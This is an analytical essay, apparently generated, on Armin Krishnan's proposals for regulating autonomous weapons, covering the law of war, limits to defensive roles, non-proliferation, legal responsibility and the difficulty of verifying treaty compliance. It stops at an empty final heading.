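# Armin Krishnan's proposals for regulating and controlling autonomous weapons

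## Why did Krishnan think autonomous weapons needed new rules?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used simple forerunners since about 1980, mainly guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles. In the 2000s, progress in robotics raised the prospect of machines that could search for people and vehicles over wide areas. Lawyers, roboticists and campaigners have argued since then about whether the existing law of war is enough to govern such machines, and states have discussed the matter at UN talks in Geneva since 2014. Armin Krishnan, a security scholar at East Carolina University in the United States, called for international regulation in *Killer Robots* (2009), one of the first books on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons.

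Krishnan studied in Munich and took his doctorate at the University of Salford in 2006, with a thesis on military privatisation. His curriculum vitae on East Carolina University's website lists his writings on autonomous weapons. "Automating War: The Need for Regulation" came out in 2009, the same year as the book. A long interview followed in 2010, in a volume on unmanned systems that Gerhard Dabringer edited in Vienna. In 2011 Krishnan wrote about unmanned vehicles and arms control for the *Journal of Law, Information and Science*. The website E-International Relations published his essay *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War* in May 2013, a few months before he moved from the University of Texas at El Paso to East Carolina. In March 2019 he gave a talk on the subject to a US Army special operations forum, according to his East Carolina University profile.

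Krishnan said in 2010 that he came to military robots by accident, while studying private military companies. At first he doubted that robots would be much use against guerrillas and terrorists, the enemies Western armies were then fighting. He then decided that this hardly mattered, because armed forces are so drawn to new technology that they adopt it and find a purpose for it later. His case for rules starts from that expectation. The first chapter of *Killer Robots* supports it mostly with examples of rapid change. The Pentagon's stock of unmanned aircraft had grown from 50 to more than 5,000 in under a decade. In a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in 2004, none of the 15 entrants got further than eight miles, but a year later five finished the course. Krishnan forecast that the most advanced armed forces would introduce lethal robots in larger numbers within five to ten years. People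 still decided when to fire from the armed drones of the time, so the aircraft figures are better evidence for the spread of unmanned weapons than for the spread of autonomous ones.

### From remote control to machines that learn

A teleoperated weapon is an unmanned weapon whose attacks a person directs from a distance. Krishnan's usual example was the Predator drone, which CIA operators used in Yemen in November 2002 to kill a group of suspected terrorists by firing a missile at their moving car. An autonomous weapon takes over the perceiving and thinking that the operator of a teleoperated weapon does. The distinction isn't sharp, because even a teleoperated aircraft usually performs some functions on its own, such as flying home when it loses contact with its pilot.

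The 2013 essay therefore treats autonomy as a spectrum with three grades, the lowest of which covers weapons that attack one target chosen in advance by a person. Krishnan's example is the cruise missile, which follows a programmed course. He saw no major ethical problem in it because a human still picks the target, which is also why it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense defined above. The essay gives the same grade to a tiny drone that searches for a particular individual by face recognition or DNA analysis and kills that person. Krishnan expected advanced armed forces to rely on such weapons for offensive missions. Three years earlier he had called covert assassination by armed microrobots an extremely worrying prospect, and had recalled the CIA's Phoenix Program in Vietnam, in which, by his figure, 20,000 South Vietnamese died. The low grade reflects only the risk that the machine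 attacks the wrong target, not how a government might use an accurate one.

In the middle are machines that follow fixed rules, for example to fire only at objects with certain features, in a certain area, under precise conditions. One is the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which finds, tracks and fires on approaching missiles by itself, according to *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and quoted Krishnan's book at length. Krishnan's book had classed the gun as "pre-programmed autonomy". He thought that such machines could obey the law of war if their designers built in the right safeguards. But they cannot adapt when circumstances change, and an enemy who works out their rules can exploit them, so he thought them useful mainly for guarding an area.

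Machines that learn are at the top. Krishnan pointed to software that improves its results by trial and error, though he named no weapon that worked this way. He worried about control, since a learning machine could develop in ways its engineers had not foreseen. It might even become clever enough to question or refuse orders, so he thought no military was likely to want one.

### What the law requires and where it falls short

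Under the rule of distinction in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, attackers must tell civilians from combatants and must not direct attacks at civilians. A weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military target breaks this rule whoever uses it. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to nearby civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders must make that judgement beforehand, and courts ask what a reasonably well-informed person in their position would have expected. In cases that no treaty covers, the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

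In a passage of his 2009 book that Human Rights Watch quote, Krishnan wrote that telling a harmless civilian from an armed insurgent "could be beyond anything machine perception could possibly do". Even so, he said in 2010 that it would be difficult to argue that international law already outlawed autonomous weapons. He reasoned roughly as follows. The law requires people to use force with discrimination and in proportion. A machine that cannot distinguish targets in general may still do so in particular settings, such as when the target is an armoured column crossing uninhabited terrain. Technology might also improve until it matched or beat human judgement, which he did not consider a high standard, given how many civilians had died through bad decisions in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. An autonomous weapon would be illegal in itself only if it were "completely and inherently incapable"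 of complying, and otherwise its legality would depend on how people used it.

Human Rights Watch disagreed on this point. It argued that telling civilians from combatants often means reading intentions, and gave the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could recognise what was happening, while a machine might register two armed people and a third charging at it. This is a strong argument against sending such a machine into a town, but it does not apply to Krishnan's case of an armoured column in the desert, so it cannot show that every autonomous weapon is unlawful everywhere. Krishnan's position still stands, but it is weakened by his admission that the desert case belonged to the 1980s and a feared Soviet attack, whereas the fighters whom Western armies met in Iraq and Afghanistan used civilian cars and trucks,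 and sometimes horses.

Krishnan was less convincing when he took the development of such weapons by more than 40 states as a sign that they were confident of resolving the legal problems. States also develop weapons whose legality is doubtful, and Krishnan himself said that nuclear weapons should be considered illegal under customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice. His answer on the Martens Clause was also incomplete. Some writers held that customary law already required a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each attack. Krishnan replied that armies had long used mines that trigger themselves, and that sea mines and anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. This reply addresses custom but not public conscience, the part of the clause on which Human Rights Watch relied. It cited a survey in which more than half of the participants found killing by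 an autonomous robot unacceptable, though it granted that the survey was descriptive and that there was no consensus.

Krishnan thought autonomous weapons needed new rules, even if they were lawful, because the existing legal and moral framework was, as he said in the same interview, "utterly unprepared" for many aspects of robotic warfare. International law had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and nobody had settled what it meant for a human to be in the loop or how to establish afterwards that one had been. As each operator took charge of more machines, he expected the machines to make most decisions alone, with people stepping in only when something went wrong. Armies could go on claiming human control while people exercised less and less of it. Legal responsibility was also unsettled. He suggested that the commander who deployed a weapon and the company that built it could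 share responsibility, but only once armies had written clear regulations for its use and manufacturers had to meet safety standards and specify its limits. He thought a government would be grossly negligent if it deployed a machine that was not predictable enough.

A more troubling argument in the book concerns military necessity, the principle that armies may use only as much force as winning requires. Krishnan wrote that once autonomous weapons were widespread and outperformed everything else, using them would become a military necessity. Each side would then have a legitimate reason to automate further, which could lead to a war run by machines. He concluded that it might be necessary to "restrict, or maybe even prohibit" them from the beginning. Military necessity does not excuse breaking the other rules of war, but Krishnan saw that armies could follow every existing rule and still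 arrive at a form of war that nobody had chosen, and that only a rule aimed at the weapons themselves would prevent this.

### Killing without risk

Krishnan thought that autonomous weapons raised ethical questions beyond the legal ones, since much that is legal is not ethical. He wrote the book because he was puzzled about what justifies killing an enemy when one's own side risks no lives. He asked whether this would be a more humane way of waging war "or its ultimate perversion," and said in 2010 that he had not found the answer. He conceded that the law of war does not require a fair fight and that commanders do not want one. But he thought that even a machine that worked perfectly and killed only combatants might produce what looked like a massacre.

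This worry is real, but it also applies to remotely piloted drones, since a Predator crew is in no more danger than the owner of an autonomous machine. Moral disengagement is a better reason for rules specific to autonomous weapons. Krishnan observed that Predator operators seemed to suffer more stress than combat jet pilots, which suggests that distance alone does not remove the burden of killing. The evidence is mixed, however, as Human Rights Watch cites reports of drone operators who felt detached and compared their work to a video game. A machine that chose its own targets would remove the burden entirely. Soldiers would become "managers of violence", who find it hard to feel responsible for acts they did not initiate. More people could then die, which Krishnan considered a moral loss even if all of them were lawful targets.

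This argument rests on the book's claim that people have a natural inhibition against killing, so strong that "most people would rather die than kill somebody". The book calls this inhibition the most powerful restraint in war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, drew nearly the opposite lesson from soldiers' emotions. He thought machines could follow the law better than people because they feel no fear or anger and have no need to protect themselves. Both men describe something true about soldiers, but neither established which effect is larger. Krishnan argued that a robot conscience, as others had proposed, would amount to a system of rules, which might work well or badly but could not replace compassion or guilt.

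### Obedient machines and their owners

By 2013 Krishnan's emphasis had moved to how governments would use autonomous weapons that obeyed orders. His book had ranged widely over possible dangers, including swarms of machines that turn on their makers, and a reviewer in the *Central European Journal of International and Security Studies* remarked on Krishnan's "uncertain attitude" to a technology he thought might also make war less deadly. He was much more definite in the essay, where he argued that autonomous weapons could certainly comply with ethical standards and that the core of the danger was "the human factor". A criminal government could turn them on its own population, and they would carry out ethnic cleansing or genocide where human soldiers would normally hesitate. Police drones might circle over cities, with authority to disable or kill people on watch lists. Human Rights Watch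 had made much the same argument about repression six months earlier, and Krishnan himself had said in 2010 that authoritarian regimes should not get the technology.

Krishnan's best illustration is a well-meaning government that equips its robots with ethical programming, then removes the safeguards when it faces defeat, hoping to avert disaster. The result is a massacre. One example of such a safeguard is Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack against the law and the weapon's orders, then weighs the likely civilian harm against the military value of the target, and holds fire if either test fails. Even if the program worked perfectly, the government that owned the weapon could switch it off, which it cannot do with its soldiers' reluctance, although training can wear that down.

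The example is hypothetical, and Krishnan cited no government that had done this. Human inhibition did not prevent past genocides, so he can claim at most that machines would make such killing faster and require fewer willing people. A treaty would probably not stop a government desperate enough to remove its own safeguards. International rules could still help if they took effect before the crisis, by limiting the weapons a government had when it became desperate.

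The essay ends by recommending international limits on the uses and capabilities of autonomous weapons, especially in offensive roles and outside war zones. The limits outside war zones matter because distinction and proportionality are rules for armed conflict. They don't apply to a police drone over a city at peace, even if its makers have carefully programmed it to obey them.

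## What limits did Krishnan propose?

In a 2009 article, Krishnan favoured a ban on particular types of offensive automatic weapon, with special provisions for defensive types. In the last chapter of his book, on dangerous futures and arms control, he supported his call for international rules with scenarios such as a full-scale war between microscopic machines. He set out specific measures in the interview that Dabringer published in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). The most important was to restrict autonomous weapons to defensive roles, and the second was to stop them spreading. He also wanted to limit their firepower, keep superintelligent computers away from weapons, divide legal responsibility between commanders and manufacturers, and end targeted killing. In 2013 he added limits on police use.

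### Defensive roles

Krishnan said in 2010 that autonomous weapons should have "purely defensive roles", in places where they were unlikely to harm civilians. Machines were not capable enough for many offensive tasks, and he thought that offensive roles might be ethically unacceptable in any case. Guarding is easier because the machine stays within a known area, its owner can warn people away, and it has to respond only to whoever comes in.

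His example was the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot from Samsung Techwin that South Korea had introduced. He said it could operate autonomously and control lethal weapons. But in *Rise of the Machines*, a staff-college paper against a ban, the Canadian major Rogers (2015) wrote that the sentry guns on the South Korean and Israeli borders find targets by themselves and then alert an operator, who decides whether to fire. If that is how armies used them, the guns are poor evidence of how a machine would behave when guarding a border alone.

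In a 2013 essay for E-International Relations, Krishnan gave older examples, such as missile defences and smart mines. He argued that these could not be used offensively, because they lack mobility and endurance, recognise only a narrow set of targets, and need a person to switch them on and reload them. He added that they tend to operate where there are no civilians, and listed international borders, the high seas, the deep sea and outer space. Borders do not belong on this list, because farmers, traders and refugees live beside most of them or cross them, and an automated sentry that fired at every intruder would endanger these people. The strip between the two Koreas is an exception, because soldiers keep people out.

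An essay from the University of Oxford, *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, denied that there is any relevant distinction between offensive and defensive killer robots. This goes too far, since a gun fixed to a fence cannot pursue anyone, but the objection holds for more mobile weapons and even for some mines. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011) listed the US Navy's CAPTOR mine among the weapons that already used lethal force without direct supervision. CAPTOR fires a torpedo at enemy submarines, and the navy can lay it in home waters to protect a harbour or off an enemy's coast to blockade a port. A rule about roles therefore has to govern how commanders use a weapon as well as its capabilities.

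Krishnan also saw that allowing sentry robots could weaken the rule. If they performed well, armies and police forces would be tempted to use such machines in attacks or inside cities. In 2013 he described robots progressing from responding to an intrusion to searching a wide area and striking first. Later in the 2010 interview, he loosened his own limit somewhat, from "purely" defensive to "primarily" defensive, and proposed capping the number of offensive weapons that might soon become autonomous rather than abolishing them.

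Krishnan accepted that his rule made autonomous weapons unsuitable for low-intensity conflicts, which include most campaigns against insurgents. Under the rule, they remained best suited to attacking armoured columns in empty country. He speculated that a taboo might develop, as it had with nuclear weapons, so that states would keep highly autonomous weapons ready for a war between major powers but refrain from using them in internal wars.

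Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought back the kind of interstate war Krishnan had thought unlikely. In 2023 journalists reported that a drone from the Ukrainian company Saker was finding and attacking Russian forces without human oversight. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, published in Foreign Affairs, took its deployment as a sign that the chance to regulate such weapons was disappearing fast. Ukraine was defending itself, but the drone's role was offensive in Krishnan's sense because it searched for targets instead of guarding a closed area. His rule would forbid such a drone even if it attacked only tanks on a stretch of front that every civilian had left, a situation close to the one he considered ideal.

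Krishnan's two tests, the weapon's role and the danger to civilians, can therefore conflict. The danger to civilians is the better test, since it was his main reason for caring about roles. An invaded country is also unlikely to accept a rule that lets its machines wait for enemy forces but not search for them. However, a test based on danger to civilians relies more on the judgement of commanders, who have reasons to underestimate that danger. Outsiders would also find it hard to apply, because they can seldom tell whether a machine or its operator chose the target. For example, *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, published by Brookings, reports only that a drone may have attacked people autonomously for the first time in March 2020.

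In 2013, Krishnan suggested that armies combine soldiers with robots of limited autonomy for attacks in high-technology wars. He said the F-22 fighter could control up to 40 drones that fly ahead and clear threats from its path, and he thought this ability was more revolutionary than its stealth or speed. This arrangement keeps a person in the area and nominally in charge, but a pilot with 40 drones could hardly consider each attack separately. Krishnan had warned of this loss of control three years earlier.

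### Less firepower, and equipment before people

Krishnan wanted to restrict the firepower of autonomous weapons, whatever their role, so that they would do less damage when they malfunctioned or chose the wrong target. Ideally, they would only disarm enemies or temporarily disable them. John Canning, a US Navy specialist in unmanned weapons, had similar ideas. Krishnan had already discussed Canning's ideas in his book, and he admitted that Canning was not entirely happy with the result.

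Canning began with what the Navy's lawyers would approve. As Canning and Dabringer explained in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, the lawyers intended to require a human in the loop for any unmanned weapon designed to target people. They were open to letting a machine fire on its own at weapons or munitions (the "bow" or the "arrow"), as long as it did not target the person using them (the "archer"). Canning found that the armed forces already had such weapons, including the Patriot missile system in one of its automatic modes. The law on landmines makes a similar distinction. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which either a soldier or a child can set off, but not anti-tank mines.

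If an enemy soldier carries a rifle, the robot could use a non-lethal weapon to separate him from it. Canning's "dream machine" would walk up to the soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. If the enemy is in a tank or a ship, the robot could disable the vehicle without destroying it. It could achieve a "mobility kill" by disabling the engine or steering, or a "mission kill" by, for example, making a hole in the tank's gun barrel. Some of the crew might still die, which Canning accepted because they are lawful targets. Krishnan also described a setting that would make the machine call a human operator whenever it needed to use lethal force.

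Krishnan liked the ideal but doubted that it would work soon. Soldiers prefer live ammunition to rubber bullets because non-lethal weapons do not reliably stop an attacker. This matters less for a robot, which risks no life if its weapon fails. But a robot with a non-lethal weapon would still target people, and computers had trouble recognising a human shape, let alone a dangerous person. Such a robot would probably hit many civilians, so its effects would have to be very mild. Krishnan doubted that the Active Denial System, a US weapon that drives people back by heating their skin, was mild enough, because of its possible long-term effects on health.

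Targeting only equipment avoids this problem, but Krishnan pointed out that destroying a military vehicle takes much more firepower than shooting a person, which puts bystanders at greater risk. His wish for weakly armed machines therefore conflicts with his preference for machines that attack equipment. Canning's mobility and mission kills partly resolve this conflict, since a small, accurate charge might be enough to stop a tank. They do not help against insurgents who travel in ordinary trucks, because the machine cannot tell an insurgent's truck from a farmer's. Krishnan concluded that using autonomous weapons among civilians did not seem right, even if the weapons were non-lethal.

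Rogers later suggested both restrictions as examples of possible regulation. Autonomous weapons might be allowed to attack only identifiable combat vehicles, or to carry only non-lethal ammunition such as rubber bullets. Either rule could protect civilians, but rubber bullets are ineffective against tanks, so a treaty would have to specify which rule applied to which machine.

### Keeping the technology from spreading

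Krishnan's second priority was to keep autonomous weapons away from authoritarian governments, terrorists and private military companies. He proposed a "military robotics control regime" and compared it with the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal, voluntary association of states formed in 1987. Its members (34 in 2009) try to stop the spread of unmanned vehicles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction.

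The comparison was a warning as well as a model. Krishnan said that cruise missile technology had spread quickly in the 1990s, that more than 25 countries could build such missiles, and that Russia, Ukraine, China and Iran had all passed the technology on. He thought the regime did not cover cruise missiles well enough and that the West could do little about it. Many more countries had bought missiles than could make them. Krishnan had cited a report to the US Congress in his book that put the number of countries with cruise or anti-ship missiles at 75. About 90 countries were believed to have unmanned aircraft.

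Even with better coverage, a new regime would need the cooperation of the main suppliers. Some of the suppliers Krishnan listed were the kind of government he wanted to keep the technology from, so they would have little reason to join. He said only that "hopefully enough countries would sign up". Software makes control harder still. Krishnan noted that an update could substantially increase the autonomy of many existing weapons. A country could therefore lawfully import a remotely controlled aircraft and make it autonomous at home, and a regime that inspected only hardware would not detect the change.

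Krishnan was less worried about terrorists using robots. He said they could have attacked with model aircraft decades earlier, and recalled that the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, had apparently wanted to kill the politician Franz Josef Strauß in 1977 with a model aircraft full of explosives. In his experience, terrorists were conservative and kept to methods that worked. If they did turn to robots, governments could respond with measures such as radio jammers. But jamming works best against a machine that depends on a radio link with its operator, and it would not stop a drone that needs neither an operator nor a satellite signal. Marchant and colleagues listed the loss of communications as one reason armed forces wanted more autonomy.

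Krishnan also proposed that governments make manufacturers of civilian robots limit what their products can do by themselves, so that nobody could easily turn them into weapons. He thought this would be relatively easy technically and that national laws would probably be enough. Such a law could stop a careless company from selling a drone that follows and strikes whatever its owner points out. It would do less to stop a skilled buyer from adding a small computer and his own software to a drone sold without autonomy. Buyers could also get unrestricted robots from any country without such a law, because small robots are easy to ship across borders.

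The Saker drone also shows that the manufacturer rule cannot restrain states. A government at war wants its companies to build autonomous weapons, and it can exempt them from any rule it imposes on civilian products. The rule can therefore address only private misuse, and it may become weaker after a war in which many engineers have learned to do what it forbids.

### Automatic retaliation and superintelligent computers

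Krishnan wanted to prevent "doomsday systems", which would retaliate automatically against any attack. His rule on defensive roles would not clearly exclude them, since they are designed only to retaliate. Unlike an ordinary missile defence, which destroys the incoming missile, a doomsday system would strike the country identified as the attacker. Such a system is meant to deter war, but it would start one if its sensors wrongly detected an attack.

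Krishnan's remarks on nuclear bombers give the reason for keeping people in this decision. He referred to the argument that these aircraft should keep their crews because people are very reluctant to use a nuclear weapon and would do so only in extreme circumstances. An algorithm has no such reluctance and does not understand the consequences. But a state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want to remove human hesitation to make retaliation certain, and the states with that fear are the ones whose agreement matters most.

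He also wanted to stop anyone from creating superintelligent computers that controlled weapons "or other important functions of society". This goes well beyond arms control, and he did not specify when a computer would count as superintelligent. In 2010 he called both dangers very hypothetical, but he thought it was probably not too soon for regulation and certainly not too soon for a public debate. Three years later he cited predictions that machines would reach human-like intelligence by 2029 or even within a decade, though he expected machine intelligence to stay specialised. The ban on automatic retaliation is the stronger proposal because even a simple program connected to the wrong missiles would be dangerous, so the case for the ban does not depend on any forecast.

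### Who would answer for a mistaken strike

Under Krishnan's plan for shared responsibility, investigators of an accident would ask whether the commander had followed the army's regulations and whether the weapon had worked as the manufacturer guaranteed.

Suppose an army puts an armed robot at a fuel depot. The manufacturer guarantees that in clear weather the robot can tell an armoured vehicle from a civilian truck 99 times out of 100. Army regulations let the commander switch it on only in clear weather and after closing the road past the depot. One morning the robot fires at a truck and kills a family.

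If the commander had left the road open or switched the robot on in a sandstorm, he would be responsible for the deaths. If he had followed the regulations, but later tests showed that the robot confused trucks with armoured vehicles one time in ten, the manufacturer would be responsible, because its guarantee was false. If the road was open and the guarantee was false, both would be responsible. But suppose that the commander closed the road, the family drove around the barrier, and tests confirmed that the robot was right 99 times out of 100. Then the commander obeyed the regulations, and the manufacturer's guarantee was true, because the truck was the one error in 100 that it allowed for.

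Krishnan's scheme does not clearly answer this question. His charge of gross negligence against governments that deploy unpredictable weapons would not settle the matter, because a government could reply that it knew the error rate and that its soldiers made more mistakes. Marchant and colleagues described a similar difficulty raised by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who considered holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible and found serious problems with each.

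Rogers doubted that manufacturers would feel much pressure even when they were at fault. The victims would mostly be poor people in countries at war who could not afford to sue an arms company, and the company could add the expected cost of accidents to its prices. He preferred to hold the commander responsible, much as an officer answers for a decision to fire artillery into a populated area. This would give commanders a reason to use the weapons carefully. It does not settle the case in which the commander was careful, where punishing him would treat bad luck as a crime. The state could pay the family regardless of who was at fault, but that would not identify anyone as responsible for the deaths.

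### Targeted killing and the police

Krishnan discussed targeted killing in his 2009 book, and in 2010 he said that the West should stop using it against terrorists. He accepted that soldiers, like police, could lawfully shoot a terrorist who posed an immediate threat and could not be arrested or stopped in another way. He compared drone strikes with ambushes of IRA members by the SAS, a British special forces unit, which had raised the same legal question without involving robots. But he seriously doubted that arrest had been impossible in every case.

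Robots made the problem worse by making it so easy to kill a particular person. "Terrorist" is a political label that governments have often applied to dissenters, and it is hard to judge how dangerous someone is from their memberships or contacts alone. These are good reasons for restraint, but they have little to do with autonomy. People chose the targets of the Predator strikes, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover such strikes. More accurate machines would not help either, since the mistake may be the decision to put someone on the target list.

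In 2013, Krishnan recommended limits on autonomous weapons outside war zones. He meant them to apply to domestic counterterrorism as well as policing. They would cover many of the killings that had worried him, if states agreed on where a war zone ends. Governments that hunt terrorists abroad have an interest in defining war zones broadly, and Krishnan had already warned in 2010 of what could follow from defining terrorism as war.

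The limit on domestic use also covers cases that Krishnan's first measure, restricting weapons to guard duty, would miss. Robots that guard a prison, or a palace against demonstrators, have a defensive role, so the first measure would not protect people from them, but a rule about policing could. Krishnan had presented border sentries as an acceptable use, but the same rule would raise doubts about them, because most borders are at peace and the people who cross them are civilians. South Korea could argue, as few other governments could, that its border with the North is a special case because the Korean War ended in an armistice and not a peace treaty.

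## Why did Krishnan reject a complete ban, and could his alternative be checked?

None of the limits Krishnan proposed amounts to a complete ban. In a 2010 interview published by Dabringer, he called outlawing a new kind of weapon the "first reflex", but he did not think states could effectively outlaw autonomous weapons completely, because the technology promised too much for the countries able to build it to ignore. In his book, he had pointed mainly to the United States, which relied on armed drones and was unwilling to give up armed robots. He also argued there against restraint by Western countries alone, because others would build the weapons anyway and the West would have to counter them, so it had better be in the lead.

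The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, expected the same military pressure to automate but concluded that states should negotiate. If every country pursues the military advantages of automation, all of them may end up worse off than if none had started, and arms control exists for such cases. States don't need treaties to give up useless weapons, so the usefulness of autonomous weapons does not show that a ban is impossible. Krishnan's argument also depends on the claim that a state which kept the ban could not be sure that its rivals were keeping it.

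The record of other bans is mixed. Most states have given up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which their armies valued, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the mine ban because they feared Russia. This fits Krishnan's view that states will not do without a useful weapon when they feel threatened, although more than 150 other states remain in the mine ban.

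Sparrow agreed with Krishnan that the United States had little incentive to negotiate in 2009 because it was so far ahead, though Sparrow expected rivals to challenge its lead within two or three decades. *Who Will Stop the Robots?*, an article from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argued that limiting unmanned systems would be difficult if not impossible, partly because they are also useful in medicine, science and industry. That is a good argument against restricting robotics as a whole, but a ban on machines that choose whom to attack would not affect surgical robots.

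### The nuclear comparison

Krishnan's main precedent was the nuclear bomb. Many scientists and philosophers lobbied to abolish it in the 1940s and 1950s, but the emerging nuclear powers refused. The world came close to total nuclear war several times but learned to live with the weapons, and Krishnan saw reasonable hope that reductions would leave too few to threaten humanity's survival. No state has used one in war since 1945. He took this record as his model for the taboo he thought might develop around autonomous weapons.

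The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest on abolition. A treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise attract only states that had no plans to build them. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked better, but they also have gaps. According to a Boston Review article on drone warfare, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the non-proliferation treaty and acquired the bomb without adverse consequences.

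The comparison with nuclear arms control fails on cost, secrecy and the number of producers. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Nuclear controls depend on the scarcity of these materials, and making either takes expensive plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can often find. Autonomous weapons need no equivalent material, and Sparrow observed that manufacturers could build unmanned weapons from commercial parts more easily than other weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, while many more were already developing military robots in 2009.

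A taboo on autonomous weapons would also be harder to maintain than the one on nuclear weapons. Everyone knows when a state has used a nuclear weapon, but a missile leaves the same crater whether a person or a program fired it, so a government could break the taboo repeatedly without anyone outside its armed forces noticing. The nuclear taboo also followed the destruction of two cities, and autonomous weapons may never produce an event that shocks the world as much.

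Keeping the weapons in reserve is also dangerous. Sparrow worried that unmanned aircraft and submarines could wait for long periods just outside a rival's territory, leaving the rival very little time to decide whether an attack had begun. If the rival sent its own machines to shadow them, an accident or a misread movement could start a war that neither government wanted. Krishnan's hopeful outcome, in which states own autonomous weapons but seldom use them, therefore requires rules about where states may station the weapons.

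### A change that leaves no outward sign

Krishnan thought a treaty becomes irrelevant if nobody can monitor compliance. His example was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which outlawed the weapons and all offensive research but did not provide for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

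The Soviet example shows that a determined state can cheat for years, but not that the convention was irrelevant, since most members never built such weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, noted that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has any compliance measures. But armies lose little by giving up these weapons. Gubrud and Altmann accepted that some autonomous weapons could be highly important militarily, so the temptation to cheat would be closer to the Soviet case.

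Cheating would also be easier to hide. If a treaty allowed teleoperated weapons such as the Predator but prohibited autonomous ones, the software updates that could defeat export controls would defeat the treaty too, because they need not change anything visible. Inspectors would have to examine the weapon closely, including its control system's source code, and Krishnan thought no state was likely to give them access to secret military technology.

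Even a state open enough to show inspectors its code could load a different version after they left. Sparrow added that engineers with an accurate simulation of the aircraft could develop and test the new software without using a real one, so there would be no test flights to observe. A ban on software that learns, which Krishnan's book had recommended, would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge what the program might learn to do as well as what it already did.

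Supporters of a ban conceded most of this. Gubrud and Altmann called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and said that converting a weapon to autonomous operation could be as simple as throwing a switch. In *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021), Alwardt found the problem still unsolved. States still wanted inspectors to treat their weapons as "black boxes". A state could demonstrate a weapon's abilities instead of opening it up, but it could easily deceive inspectors by leaving out whatever it wanted to hide.

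### What a cap can count

Krishnan suggested an upper limit on all military robots of a certain size, whether autonomous or teleoperated, and thought this might be the most promising way to restrict them. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) had set a precedent by limiting tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and its negotiators deliberately worded the definitions to cover these weapons with or without a crew. The definition of a battle tank, for example, required a weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres, both of which inspectors could check without knowing anything about software.

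In a hypothetical example of such a cap, two rival states agree that each may own at most 200 armed unmanned aircraft with an empty weight above 500 kilograms. One state declares 180, and inspectors count 180. It has 60 crews, each able to fly one aircraft at a time, so it can send up only 60 at once. Overnight, it installs software that lets all 180 find and attack targets by themselves. It can now send up three times as many aircraft, but the inspectors' count is the same.

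The cap has still helped the rival, which could plan its defences knowing that it would never face more than 200 of these aircraft, whatever controlled them. Without a cap, the first state could have bought 1,000 aircraft and waited for the software. If it tried to hide an extra 100, it would need hangars, runways, mechanics and spare parts, which satellites or inspectors would have a fair chance of finding. Krishnan did not consider a cap urgent in 2010, because armed forces could operate only a limited number of aircraft remotely at one time anyway. He wanted the treaty in place before that limit disappeared.

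The main gap is small drones, which weigh too little to count toward the quota. If each large aircraft costs $20 million, the full quota of 200 costs $4 billion. For one per cent of that, the state could buy 20,000 drones at $2,000 each, every one weighing a few kilograms and carrying a small explosive charge. The negotiators could lower the weight threshold to one kilogram, but then the treaty would also cover machines that spray crops, inspect bridges and deliver parcels. If farmers and companies owned 100,000 of these, inspectors would have to work out which were weapons.

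Inspectors would often be unable to count unmanned weapons. Alwardt explains that counting works only for systems with distinctive military features that their owner cannot remove. The ability to carry a heavy load used to be a reliable sign of a military purpose, but civilian drones now carry cargo and scientific instruments, and an owner can take weapons off before an inspection and put them back later. Krishnan's book also adopted a proposal to ban very small robots, which Altmann defined as those smaller than roughly 20 to 50 centimetres. Shops now sell camera drones of that size to anyone, so a general ban would be very hard to enforce. The war in Ukraine, where both sides use cheap drones in huge numbers, has made these verification problems much more serious than they looked in 2010.

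Krishnan knew that a treaty would depend on how it defined a military robot. A cruise missile that selects its own target is a robot under many definitions. If the treaty included cruise missiles, states would refuse to limit weapons they already owned, and if it used a narrow definition, they would design new weapons to fall outside it. He therefore suggested, as another option, a series of treaties on particular types, such as armed unmanned aircraft of a certain size or land vehicles, which could each be defined by features that inspectors can measure. He expected these negotiations to be even harder, or at least slower, because armed forces have different priorities for each type. Separate treaties would also prevent useful bargains, such as a state with many drones accepting limits on them in return for limits on a rival's unmanned submarines.

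Both options can be checked largely because they do not restrict autonomy. The state in the example could comply while owning 200 fully autonomous aircraft. The cap would make a war between machines smaller, but it would not address the moral disengagement or the massacres by obedient machines that Krishnan feared. He relied on restricting the weapons to defensive roles to address those dangers, but inspectors could not verify that restriction by counting weapons.

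### Recording the human decision

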